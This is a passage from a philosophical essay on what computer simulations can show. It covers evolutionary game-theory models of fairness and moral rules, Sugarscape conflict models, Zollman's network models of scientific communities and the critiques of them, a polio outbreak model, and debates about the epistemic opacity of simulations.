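D'Arms and colleagues object to Skyrms's assumption that players tend to meet their own kind. This correlation helps fairness because fair players do well together, but greedy players do terribly together and would prefer to avoid one another. A greedy player who can find modest partners gets two-thirds of the cake every time, more than any fair player. D'Arms and colleagues therefore let players be either more or less likely than chance to meet their own kind, and they argue that Skyrms's account does much worse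 in this more realistic model. Both sides agree about the consequences of correlation but disagree about which correlations exist among real people, and running more simulations can't settle that disagreement.

Other philosophers changed different assumptions. Tennant (1999), in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, gave the three dispositions a genetic basis and reached very different conclusions. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, defended his equation as a model of people imitating one another, so genes would not matter. Alexander (2000), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, answered D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model, in which players deal with their neighbours. If people copy successful neighbours, similar people will tend to live near each other, which is a reason to expect the correlation that Skyrms had assumed. This reasoning applies better to villages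 than to markets, where people often deal with strangers.

### Thirty-one moral rules

The researchers above each studied one game. Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck (2024) compare moral rules across every two-person game in which both players have the same two choices and the same possible payoffs. Their paper, *Morality*, is a draft they mark as preliminary. They start with five ways of scoring an outcome. A selfish agent counts its own payoff, an empathetic agent counts the other player's, and a utilitarian takes the average of the two. A maximin agent counts whichever payoff is lower. A Kantian counts what it would get if both players made the choice it is making.

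The other 26 rules combine principles, and an agent with one of these rules chooses a principle and an action together, looking for the highest score. The researchers ran 100,000 games for each of the 961 pairings, with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1. In each game they found the equilibria, treated them as equally likely, and recorded the agents' actual payoffs.

When both players follow the same rule, agents that combine utilitarian and Kantian scoring do best, earning 94.5 per cent of the highest possible average payoff. Purely utilitarian and purely Kantian agents each earn 72.7 per cent, although they reason differently. Selfish agents earn 60.5 per cent and maximin agents 49.6 per cent.

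The ranking of the rules changes when their followers have to compete with selfish agents. The payoffs here are averages multiplied by 100. Two utilitarians earn about 33 each and two selfish agents about 28, but a utilitarian who meets a selfish agent earns only 25, so utilitarians die out in a mixed population. A Kantian earns about 33 from either a selfish agent or another Kantian. Selfish agents earn 50 from Kantians and 28 from each other, so the two types do equally well when Kantians make up a quarter of the population. Only eight of the 31 rules survive, and all eight include the Kantian rule. The most successful combines Kantian and selfish scoring, and its followers settle at 60 per cent of the population.

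Surprisingly, a Kantian does better against selfish players than selfish players do against each other. The stag hunt suggests why. Two selfish hunters may both settle for hare. But the players in this simulation know whom they face, and a selfish hunter who knows that her partner is a Kantian, and so will hunt stag, does best by hunting stag too. The lone deontologist went hungry among hare hunters only because they didn't know what he would do.

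The results look less encouraging in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperator, an agent that combines selfish and Kantian scoring gets its highest score, 5, by selfishly defecting. Against a defector, selfish defection scores 1, but Kantian cooperation scores 3, because the agent would get 3 if both cooperated. So this agent defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, which is the reverse of tit for tat.

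Followers of all eight surviving rules cooperate with a selfish opponent in the prisoner's dilemma and earn nothing, where another selfish agent would have earned 1. None of these rules would survive in a world that contained only prisoner's dilemmas. They do well because only about one in twelve of the random games has that structure. Studtmann and colleagues acknowledge that drawing payoffs from a uniform distribution limits their conclusions, and they plan to try other distributions.

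A combined agent also has to compare a Kantian score of 3 with a selfish score of 5, as though both principles measured the same thing. Most moral philosophers would deny that duty competes with self-interest by getting a higher score. But the published framework behind the draft has some empirical support. In *Angels and devils on our shoulders* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2025), agents in a prisoner's dilemma choose between empathy and selfishness. They cooperate more when the stakes are high and less when defecting is more tempting, which largely matches experiments with people.

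### Virtue, basic income and violence

Agents in these games make only one decision and don't need to find food. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, put learning agents in a virtual world where they must balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper. Small neural networks represent the agents' virtues, meaning their dispositions to act in certain ways. After each action, the agent strengthens or weakens the disposition behind it, depending on whether the action brought the agent closer to flourishing, or *eudaimonia*. Stenseke reports that the agents learn to handle cooperation problems without a rule requiring them to cooperate.

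This shows that a programmer can represent some central ideas of virtue ethics, which many had thought too vague to program. But the programmer chooses what counts as flourishing, so the result doesn't show that virtue leads to cooperation in general. If flourishing meant collecting the most food, agents might learn very different habits by the same method.

*A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict* (Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, 2025) uses Sugarscape, a model in which agents move around a grid collecting the sugar and spice they need to stay alive. Agents can trade, lend, have children and catch diseases. They can also kill members of other tribes and take some of their wealth. The richer agent always wins, so agents attack only those who are poorer.

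The researchers compared three kinds of society. In the first, everyone is greedy and moves to wherever the most resources are, including what they could take by killing. The second is the same, except that everyone receives 1 sugar and 1 spice at every step as a basic income. In the third there is no basic income, but agents choose their moves by adding up the happiness of everyone affected. Each society began with 250 agents and ran for 5,000 steps, from 200 different starting points. The table gives the number of societies, out of 200, that died out:

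| Tribes | Most an attacker can take | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

In the first row, a basic income protects greedy societies almost as well as morality does, but when an attacker can take 3 units instead of 2, more than half the societies with a basic income die out. The first row alone is therefore not enough to recommend a basic income as a substitute for morality. Extra food helps people who would have starved, but attackers still have a reason to kill them.

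The success of the utilitarian societies is easier to foresee. An agent that counts its victim's happiness will seldom find that killing produces the best total, and everyone in these societies follows the same rule, so we should expect much of the peace. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski conclude that AI agents in shared environments need to reason ethically, partly because different companies with different aims will build them. That also makes it doubtful that all such agents will share one principle, so it would be useful to test societies in which only some are utilitarian. The researchers plan to find out how many greedy intruders a cooperative society can withstand. The number could be small, since pure utilitarians died out among selfish agents in the random games, although Sugarscape is a very different world.

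### From what spreads to what is right

In the random games, the rule that combines Kantian morality with selfishness attracts the most followers in a mixed society, but this does not show that we ought to follow it. Studtmann and colleagues write that, if success in mixed societies is the criterion of moral correctness, then it is false that one should always act on universalisable rules. No simulation can show that this is the right criterion, and they leave the choice between their two winning rules to metaethics.

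Any argument from a simulation to a moral conclusion needs a premise about value. Suppose a simulation shows that a rule would make everyone poorer. We can conclude that we shouldn't adopt the rule only if we also assume that we shouldn't make everyone poorer without a good reason. That premise may be too obvious to mention, but it doesn't come from the simulation. Behavior that succeeds in a simulation is also often unattractive. Reciprocal cooperators prosper by exploiting trusting people, and a population that is half greedy is as stable as one that is entirely fair. Skyrms (2007) notes that existing social contracts are not altogether admirable, and that we can try to change them.

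*A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) describes models like Skyrms's as attempts to explain the morality people have, not to say what morality ought to be. Critics doubt that the models explain it, because a modeler typically decides in advance that demanding half is the fair strategy, then claims to have explained fairness when that strategy spreads. Volkov also discusses D'Arms's complaint that nothing in such a model corresponds to guilt. If people demand half only because they would otherwise lose cake, feeling bad about demanding more serves no purpose. Volkov thinks modelers can meet this objection by representing moral emotions explicitly. That would better explain why people value fairness, but it still wouldn't show that they are right to value it.

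Rule consequentialists can use results of this kind more than other moral theorists can, because they judge a rule by what happens when people generally accept it. But they have to decide what "generally" means. In the random games, utilitarian and Kantian scoring are equally good if everyone follows them. If a tenth of the population is selfish, average payoffs across the whole society, again multiplied by 100, are 34.8 with Kantians and 33.3 with utilitarians. If half are selfish, the average with Kantians rises to 36.1, which is better than if everyone were a Kantian, because two Kantians always make the same choice and so do badly when it would be best for one to go first and the other to wait. But the selfish get most of the benefit, and a rule consequentialist has to decide whether that matters. They also have to decide whether it is better for a society to have more members or happier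 ones, which philosophers have argued about for decades. In Sugarscape, with four tribes and the lower limit on what attackers can take, societies with a basic income had larger populations on average than utilitarian ones, but their members were less happy.

Contractarians think that moral rules are those that suitably placed people would agree to. Simulations can help by showing which agreements would last once people were free to break them. In the cake model, for example, everyone in the half-greedy population would gain by agreeing to equal shares, but nobody can gain by switching alone, so they have reason to agree collectively. Danielson's result raises a difficulty for a contractarian like Gauthier, who derives morality from self-interest. If the most rational agents exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally, he has to either accept that unconditional cooperators have no claim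 to better treatment or find a reason to treat them better that doesn't rest on self-interest. Contractarians who require agreement under fair conditions can exclude exploitation from the start, but they then need a separate argument about what is fair.

Deontologists should be the most cautious, even when the agents are called Kantian. The Kantian agent in these games calculates how many points it would get if everyone acted alike, whereas Kant asked what a person could will without contradiction. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) describes a related idea, the "Kantian equilibrium", as having a quite loose connection to Kant and suggests that it may really express rule utilitarianism. Simulations can still help a deontologist apply a principle she already accepts. In the table of Danielson's four types, the constant defector gets 5 of its 8 points from the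 unconditional cooperator. If she accepts a duty not to support wrongdoers, she might therefore wonder whether she should cooperate with everyone, though the duty itself would not come from the arithmetic.

Whether a particular act is wrong often depends on facts that a simulation leaves out. In Skyrms's game the cake belongs to nobody, which is why an equal split seems fair. Suppose that one player baked it, or that the other hasn't eaten for two days. If the demands and payoffs stay the same, the program will run as before, but many people would no longer think that each player should get half. A modeller could add a variable for who baked the cake, but would first have to decide that this matters, by comparing our judgements about the original case and the changed one.

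Likewise, a simulation can show how much a reciprocal cooperator earns by cheating people who would have cooperated anyway, and what happens to a society where this cheating spreads. To judge whether the cheating wrongs its victims, a philosopher might imagine a neighbour who lends her tools to anyone who asks and never complains when they aren't returned. Most people would think it wrong to keep a ladder borrowed from her, even if the borrower gains more than she loses and nobody else finds out. Someone who disagrees needs an argument about property, trust or harm, which running the simulation for longer won't provide.

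## What a model with false assumptions can show

The players in Skyrms's game want only cake, and the people in Granovetter's crowd never make mistakes. Such assumptions are called idealisations. Modellers know they are false and make them on purpose to keep a model simple enough to analyse. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman say the criticism they hear most often is that a philosopher's model contains too many false assumptions to teach anyone anything. A political philosopher once told one of them that an economist's model couldn't possibly be relevant to philosophy, because philosophers want valid arguments with true premises.

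That criticism treats the assumptions as assertions, but the modeller usually asserts only that if agents followed these rules, the group would behave like this. This conditional can be true even if no real agent follows the rules. How useful it is depends on what people use it to claim. The examples in this table concern communities of scientists, which Zollman modelled in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

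| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | Sharing more results can make a community less reliable | A correct program in which it happens, run often enough to rule out a fluke |
| A conclusion doesn't follow from its premises | Even if scientists are honest and want the truth, sharing may not help them | The same, in a model where the premises are true |
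| A variable matters | Who talks to whom affects what a field comes to believe | Runs that change only this variable, at settings that real fields might have |
| A mechanism explains a real case | A field dropped a good theory because one unlucky result spread too widely | Evidence that this happened in that field, and that other explanations fit less well |
| A policy will work | Scientists should wait before circulating their results | Evidence about how large the effect is in real fields, what else the policy would do, and whether something else would work better |

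### Doctors choosing between two treatments

Zollman begins with four medical researchers. They know how well the current treatment for a disease works, but they don't know whether a new treatment is better or worse. A, B, C and D put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively. Each uses the treatment that seems better to them, so only C and D try the new one. It is better, but C and D both get disappointing results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

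In Bayesian updating, people multiply their odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × P(result, if better) / P(result, if worse)

D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94 to 1. If she knows only her own result, her odds fall by a third to 1.29 to 1, a probability of 0.56, and she tries the new treatment again. If she also hears about C's result, her odds fall to 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46, and she gives up, as does everyone else. They will never discover their mistake, because they learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one. The chance that C and D both get such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

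Sharing could also have helped. If C and D had both got encouraging results, which had a 36 per cent chance of happening, A and B would have heard about them and switched to the better treatment at once. The example therefore doesn't show whether sharing is harmful on balance.

To find out, Zollman simulated a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment works half the time. The new one works with probability 0.501, but the agents know only that its success rate is either 0.501 or 0.499, and each starts with a random degree of belief in the higher figure. In every round, agents who think the higher figure more likely try the new treatment on 1,000 patients, and the rest use the old one. If k out of n patients recover with the new treatment, an agent who learns of this multiplies her odds by

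(0.501 / 0.499)^(2k − n).

For example, 510 recoveries in 1,000 patients raise her odds by about 8 per cent, and 490 lower them by about as much. She updates on her own results and those of everyone she is in contact with. A run ends when all the agents have gone back to the old treatment or all are more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman compared three networks. In a ring, agents hear only from the two agents next to them. A wheel is a ring in which one agent is also connected to everyone. In a complete network, everyone is connected to everyone else. Over 10,000 runs at each network size, the ring reached the right answer most often and the complete network least often. When the complete network succeeded, though, it was much faster.

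He then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparse networks did better. How unequally the links were distributed did not correlate with success, so the wheel did worse because it had more links, not because one agent was at the centre.

Sparse networks do better because a run of bad luck affects fewer agents. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed treatment in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. In a sparse network, some agents don't see those results, continue with the new treatment and eventually get results good enough that their neighbours switch back to it. Zollman concluded that when accuracy matters above all else, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals". This sounds like advice to real scientists,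 and such advice needs far more evidence than a claim about what is possible.

### Where the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) reran the model with a much wider range of parameters. With 10 agents and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and there was no difference at 0.525 and above.

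A short calculation suggests that this is because there are fewer misleading results to spread when the better treatment's success rate is higher. At a success rate of 0.501, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients contain fewer than 500 recoveries, and so count against the better treatment. The figure falls to about 25 per cent at 0.51 and about 5 per cent at 0.525.

Larger communities also gain little from isolation, because together they collect so much evidence. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rate, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few people would accept that delay to avoid an error that occurs in less than 1 per cent of runs.

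Zollman wrote that the three networks kept the same order at any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, so less connected networks may still have an advantage too small for them to detect in their runs. An advantage that small would not justify limiting communication between scientists.

His original setting is also extreme for medicine. By the standard formula, a trial would need nearly four million patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent, and about 6,300 if the rates were 50 and 52.5 per cent. But Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect grows when each agent collects less data in a round. A few small teams studying a rare disease might therefore show the effect even if the two treatments differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody has measured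 how many real fields work under conditions where the effect appears.

Changing the agents' rules can reverse the effect. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman studied agents who sometimes try the option they think is worse. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran that model, the ring did better than the complete network if agents did this 5 per cent of the time, but worse if they did it 35 per cent of the time. Both advantages shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. More connected networks also do better in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which some agents try only to win the community over to their own view.

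Experiments with people give the idea some support. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews several in which people in a network searched a large set of options for the best one. Limiting what they could learn from one another sometimes improved the group's performance, because they tried more varied options. But these people weren't choosing between two treatments, so the experiments don't test the original model directly.

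In an experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, people formed an opinion, saw the opinions of others in their network and could then revise their own. Errors were smaller in a network with fewer links than in a complete one. Rosenstock and colleagues count this as some evidence for an effect like the one in the model. But participants received no new evidence during the task, so nobody could have lost the chance to learn by abandoning a good option too early. Sparse networks can evidently do better for more than one reason, so better performance alone doesn't show that the model's explanation is correct.

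### When agreement between models is evidence

To test how robust a result is, modellers may change a parameter, as Rosenstock and colleagues did with the success rate, or replace a rule, as Macy and Evtushenko did with Granovetter's. If a result appears under several different false assumptions, it doesn't depend on any one of them. Rosenstock and colleagues agree with the philosophers who think robust results have better support, but others, including Nancy Cartwright, hold that robustness analysis can't support a model's results.

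Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much a model's results can depend on its parameters. A hundred agents live on a grid. Each has five features, such as diet and style of dress, and each feature has one of ten values. An agent interacts with a neighbour with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match, and then copies one of the neighbour's features that differs from its own. The society typically ends up divided into three groups, each sharing no features with the groups next to it. With 15 values per feature instead of ten, there are 20 groups. If there are 15 features instead of five, the average is 1.2 groups, so most societies don't divide at all. Whether copying one's neighbours leads to a few separate cultures therefore depends on two numbers with no obvious real counterparts. Someone who ran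 only the original version might not notice this.

Even a result that appears in many models may come from something they all assume. Zollman compares Axelrod's model with two others that predict polarisation. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, agents average opinions close to their own, and in the program Laputa, they use experience to judge how reliable the others are. In all three, society divides into groups whose members trust one another and distrust outsiders.

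Axelrod, Hegselmann and Krause build this distrust into the rules. Axelrod's agents never interact with a neighbour who has nothing in common with them, and Hegselmann and Krause's agents ignore any opinion too far from their own. Both populations unsurprisingly divide, and the agreement between the two models is little evidence that real people stop listening to those who disagree with them. Laputa is better evidence because its agents develop distrust while trying to find out whom to believe, though it too assumes a particular way of learning.

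A shared assumption can make it much more likely that several models are all wrong. Suppose three models each have a one-in-five chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 125. If the only possible source of error is an assumption they share, the chance is one in five, and adding a hundred more models with the same assumption wouldn't reduce it.

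The same warning applies to the most robust finding about scientific communities, that they benefit when members hold different views for a while before they agree. Rosenstock and colleagues report that this holds in all the models they discuss. But in these models a community learns about an option only when somebody chooses it. As Zollman notes, if scientists were passive observers, evidence about a treatment might still arrive after they had all abandoned it. Astronomers are often passive observers, since their choice of theory doesn't affect whether a star explodes. The agreement among the models is therefore a better guide to medicine than to astronomy, because someone has to try a treatment before anyone can learn from it.

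### Whether a bare possibility is worth anything

Several critics think philosophers' models have too little connection to evidence. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold says this of the simulations of cooperation that followed Axelrod's tournaments. Modellers spent decades varying the strategies, the payoffs and the chance of mistakes, but seldom compared the results with real cases of cooperation. The first tournaments had already shown that reciprocity can sustain cooperation, so it is unclear what anyone learned about people or animals from the many later variations.

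According to Mayo-Wilson and Zollman, Michael Thicke objects that nobody has validated most philosophers' models, as do Carlo Martini and Manuela Fernández Pinto. The objection is particularly serious for models of science, because scientists leave dated records of what they claimed and whom they worked with. A modeller of science therefore has less excuse for avoiding data than a modeller of Hobbes's state of nature.

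A programmer who is free to choose the assumptions can make almost anything happen in a model, so it is a weak defence to reply, as defenders often do, that a model is only meant to show what is possible. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, either sparse or well-connected networks can do better, depending on how often the agents experiment. Learning only that communication can help or harm adds little to our knowledge of real science.

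Mayo-Wilson and Zollman answer that many uses of a model don't require validation. This is right for claims about possibility, but showing that something is possible is interesting only if people had some reason to think it impossible. Rosenstock and colleagues give a good example. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that words couldn't get their meanings by convention unless people already had a language in which to agree on one. Skyrms's simulations show that words can get their meanings by convention without a prior language, through simple learning. Because Quine had said this couldn't happen at all, one set of conditions in which it does is enough to refute him, even if those conditions are rare.

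The answer also applies, within limits, to claims that one thing follows from another. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman say that people who make science policy often assume that sharing is always beneficial if scientists are honest and want the truth. The model refutes that assumption but not the weaker claim that sharing is usually beneficial, which is probably what most of these people would say if pressed.

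A counterexample also has to satisfy the premises of the argument it attacks, and it is debatable whether Zollman's model does. His doctors are honest, but they always use the treatment that seems best at the moment, even though trying the other one might teach them something useful for later patients. They also learn nothing from seeing a colleague still use the new treatment. A more sophisticated agent might suspect that the colleague had seen good results, and might ask her about them. The model therefore shows that sharing can harm honest scientists who reason in this rather short-sighted way, but it doesn't refute an argument that assumes scientists plan ahead.

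Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's answer only partly succeeds for claims that a variable matters. They cite a model by Mayo-Wilson in which honest miscommunication and network structure affect whether it is wise to believe what others report. The model gives philosophers who had ignored these factors a reason to consider them. But whether they matter in a real community depends on the conditions there. In Zollman's model, for example, who talks to whom makes a difference only when the better treatment is hard to identify.

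Rosenstock and colleagues describe his model as a "how-potentially" story, meaning that it shows something that might occur in real communities and deserves further research. They add that this research is worthwhile mainly if the effect is reasonably robust, or if there is reason to think real communities meet the conditions for it. This is a sensible test, because researchers can't investigate every effect that appears in a simulation.

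### Explaining a real case

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) motivates a later version of his model with the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Three decades later the idea turned out to be largely right. The case closely resembles that of the four researchers, but the resemblance doesn't establish that the field went wrong because the study was too widely read. A historian would want evidence that running the simulation again can't provide, about who had been looking for bacteria before 1954, who stopped because of the study, and whether doctors had other reasons to lose interest, such as treatments that seemed to work well enough.

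Mayo-Wilson and Zollman point out that physicists successfully assume perfectly spherical planets and frictionless planes, so an explanation can succeed despite a false assumption. However, physicists can confidently treat a planet as a sphere because the resulting predictions match what astronomers see, and models of scientific communities have no comparable record of accurate predictions.

In 2000 the economist Robert Sugden defended unrealistic models in a way that doesn't require such a record. He thought of a model such as Schelling's as a description of an imaginary world. We infer something about a real city from it by induction, rather like we do from what we know of other cities. The inference is stronger if the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how the world works. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman cite Sugden for the point that inference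 from a model to the world is always inductive. They think we should ask whether a model resembles the world in the respects that matter to the question, not whether its assumptions are true.

Sugden's account explains why Schelling's model seems to teach us something about cities, even though it places people on a chessboard. The model seems credible because most of us can imagine moving house if we felt outnumbered. But credibility is a judgement about social life, and such judgements are more reliable for the rules that individuals follow than for the behaviour of a whole group. A credible model also only makes an explanation worth considering.

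### Recommending a policy

Advice to scientists needs the most evidence. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's best reply to the critics on this point is that arguments without a model usually have no better support. Medical and scientific journals often publish short proposals for reforming science, which may include survey data and a statistical analysis. Even with such data, concluding that a reform would work requires an assumption about how scientists and institutions would respond to it, and the proposals' writers seldom state or test that assumption. If data to validate a simulation don't exist, data to test this assumption probably don't exist either.

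This is a good reason not to prefer the journal proposal to the simulation, but it isn't a reason to adopt what either recommends, since both may be inadequate. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman also say that a weak inductive argument is better than none. In their example, early Covid-19 models were often wrong, but governments couldn't wait for validated ones. That is convincing when a decision is urgent. Deciding how scientists should communicate rarely is, so there is usually time to try a reform on a small scale first.

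A policy can also have effects that the original model leaves out. According to Zollman, a community can keep its opinions diverse either by limiting information or by having members with extreme beliefs. If it does both, the scientists never agree on the truth. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that the mechanisms that keep opinions diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest other remedies that don't require scientists to ignore good data. A field could demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory, or include some stubborn people who keep testing unpopular ideas.

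### A model fitted to an outbreak

*The potential impact of expanding target age groups for polio immunization campaigns*, a study of the 2010 polio outbreak in Tajikistan, shows what a model needs to support a claim about a particular intervention. Its model of the three affected regions uses equations to track how many people are in each group, such as those still at risk of infection, and has no separate agents. With the immunization campaign as it actually took place, the model gives 481 cases for the year, and the simulated outbreak is broadly consistent with the recorded one.

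In the model, there would have been 19 fewer cases, a reduction of about 4 per cent, if all four rounds of vaccination had covered children up to the age of 14. If all four had covered only children up to 5, there would have been 2 more cases.

In the model, the outbreak peaks and starts to decline on its own before the first round of vaccination, so vaccinating older children as well comes too late to make much difference. The campaign was still worthwhile, because without it the model gives 195 more cases and the virus spreads for 55 days longer.

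The model separates the effect of vaccination from what would have happened anyway, which nobody could observe. *Estimating epidemic dynamics with genomic and time series data* reports that cases rose substantially in early 2010, a vaccination campaign began in May, and the outbreak then abated. From those events alone, a reader could easily be misled into concluding that the campaign ended the outbreak and that a wider campaign would have ended it much sooner.

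These results deserve more confidence than advice based on Zollman's model because the researchers could match their model to a real outbreak, and because doctors know a good deal about how polio spreads and how well the vaccine works. The researchers also asked a narrow question, about four rounds of vaccination in one country, whereas a claim about how scientists should communicate covers many fields that may differ in every parameter.

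But a good fit doesn't prove that a model is right, since different models can match the same outbreak and disagree about what a wider campaign would have done. It helps if researchers reach similar conclusions with different models and data. In *Quantifying the Impact of Expanded Age Group Campaigns for Polio Eradication*, Wagner, Behrend and colleagues (2014) used a model that represents individuals separately and fitted it to immunity data from Zaria, Nigeria, where polio was endemic. They found that vaccinating older children as well would not significantly improve the prospects of eradication. Their study concerned a different place and question, so it doesn't retest the Tajikistan result, but it does show that the small benefit of a wider age range isn't peculiar to one kind of model or one set of data.

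The two models could still share a mistake. *The Role of Adults in Poliovirus Transmission to Infants and Children* (John, Dharmapalan and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have neglected the likely role of adults in keeping the virus circulating. If both models understate that role, both could be wrong about which ages to vaccinate, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. Researchers would have to measure how often adults infect children.

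## Whether a result nobody can follow step by step is a good reason

A reader who doubts Kant's argument about promises can check it sentence by sentence, but nobody can do that with most simulations. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) ran a model in which ten simulated scientists could each take up to 50,000 steps, or 500,000 in total. Checking all 500,000 at one step a second, without sleeping, would take nearly six days, and there were 100 runs.

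Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to people who don't know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if, by their nature, they could never know all of it. Opacity is relative to the knower, so a being that could check a billion steps a second might find the same program transparent. Durán (2018), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, explains that someone who stopped an opaque program halfway to inspect it couldn't reconstruct its earlier steps or predict its later ones.

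Humphreys thinks results that nobody can follow step by step change the theory of knowledge, because people are no longer the final authority on what science has found. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, doubt that simulation raises many new philosophical problems. They think most of the supposedly new ones are versions of old problems from elsewhere in philosophy, and the rest are mainly mathematical or psychological. They may be right, but an old problem can still be a good reason to doubt a result.

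People who call a simulation opaque may be making different complaints. Some mean that it has too many steps to check, as with the thousandth row of Rule 110. Others mean that the program may not do what its description says, which can happen even in a ten-step run. Still others accept the result but want to know why it happened. Even a correct derivation may not satisfy them, since Granovetter could derive the sudden jump in the size of the riot in his model by algebra and still had no sociological explanation for it.

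### Argument, experiment or opaque thought experiment

How much these complaints matter depends partly on what a simulation is. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) hold that a simulation is an argument carried out by a machine. The modeller's assumptions are the premises, and the program derives a conclusion from them.

Monte Carlo simulations are a hard case for this view because they use random numbers, which can make them look like experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of estimating π. If you drop objects at random onto a square with a circle that just fits inside it, about π/4 of them will land in the circle. So if 7,850 out of 10,000 do, π is roughly 4 × 0.785 = 3.14. This estimate follows from geometry and the laws of probability, and we learn nothing about the objects from it. Beisbart and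 Norton argue that Monte Carlo simulations in general give us knowledge only by inference from assumptions.

If they are right, a simulation has exactly as much authority as its premises and reasoning. A long simulation is no more of a problem than a long proof. A programming error is more serious, because the conclusion then follows from premises that nobody meant to assert.

Modellers often describe their work as experimenting. They set up a population, change one factor, and are sometimes surprised by the result. If simulations are experiments, their opacity is nothing unusual, since chemists don't follow every molecule either. But what an experiment can show depends on what it is performed on. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working scale model of San Francisco Bay to study proposed engineering works, and the water in the model obeyed the same laws as the water in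 the bay. Barberousse and colleagues, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, point out that a computer, as a physical object, doesn't follow the same equations as the thing it simulates. Running Granovetter's model is therefore an experiment on a program, and a modeller needs a further argument to apply the result to real crowds.

Some philosophers now prefer to compare simulations to scientific instruments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People trust a thermometer partly because it reads zero in melting ice. By the same reasoning, they could ask a modeller to show that a program gives the right answer when the answer is already known.

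In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) discuss evolutionary models in artificial life. They contrast the view that a simulation is a realistic copy of a natural system with the view that it is a kind of thought experiment. They take the second view, but call the thought experiment opaque because its outcome follows from its assumptions without being visible in them. The modeller therefore has to investigate the simulation itself before arguing from it. This seems the most useful of the three accounts. It is consistent with Beisbart and Norton's view of where the result comes from, and it explains why modellers, like experimenters, vary the conditions to find out why their own program did what it did.

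Sanjay Chandrasekharan, Nancy Nersessian and Vrishali Subramanian have argued that computer modelling is largely replacing thought experiments in science, because scientists increasingly study systems too complicated to work through in the head. El Skaf and Stuart (2025), in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, however, report an argument by El Skaf and Imbert that thought experiments and computational models can sometimes substitute for each other in function, but not epistemically. This may mean that we can use either to find out what a scenario leads to, but our reasons for believing the answer are different. Galileo's readers work through the contradiction about the tied stones for themselves, whereas readers of a simulation have to trust a program and the people who wrote it. Buzzoni (2025), in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments*, also finds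 a subtle but important distinction between the two methods.

The claim that simulation is replacing thought experiments is plausible for storms and epidemics, but much less so for cases like Galileo's falling stones, where the thought experiment exposes a contradiction and there is nothing for a computer to calculate.

### Simulated scientists who went nowhere

Weisberg and Muldoon wanted to know whether science benefits when researchers choose their projects in different ways. They represented a field of research as a 101-by-101 grid with its opposite edges joined. Each square is a way of studying the topic, and its height represents how significant the results would be. Two hills rise from flat ground where there is nothing significant to find. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, "mavericks" look for untried ones, and a control group ignores what others have done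 and tries to climb.

No population of ten followers alone found both peaks, and only 3 per cent found even one. Adding mavericks seemed to help greatly, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that Weisberg and Muldoon's control group searched more slowly than its published description implies. According to that description, control scientists in the desert walk straight ahead, with a 2 per cent chance at each step of changing direction. They should have searched well, because a straight path in almost any direction on a grid like this eventually crosses every square. Alexander and colleagues simulated ten agents who only walked straight ahead, and these took 1,855 steps on average to find both peaks, compared with the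 6,075 that Weisberg and Muldoon had reported for the control group. Ten agents who wandered the desert at random took only 249. The wanderers had a better method of climbing once they reached a hill, but that could hardly make them 24 times faster than the control group.

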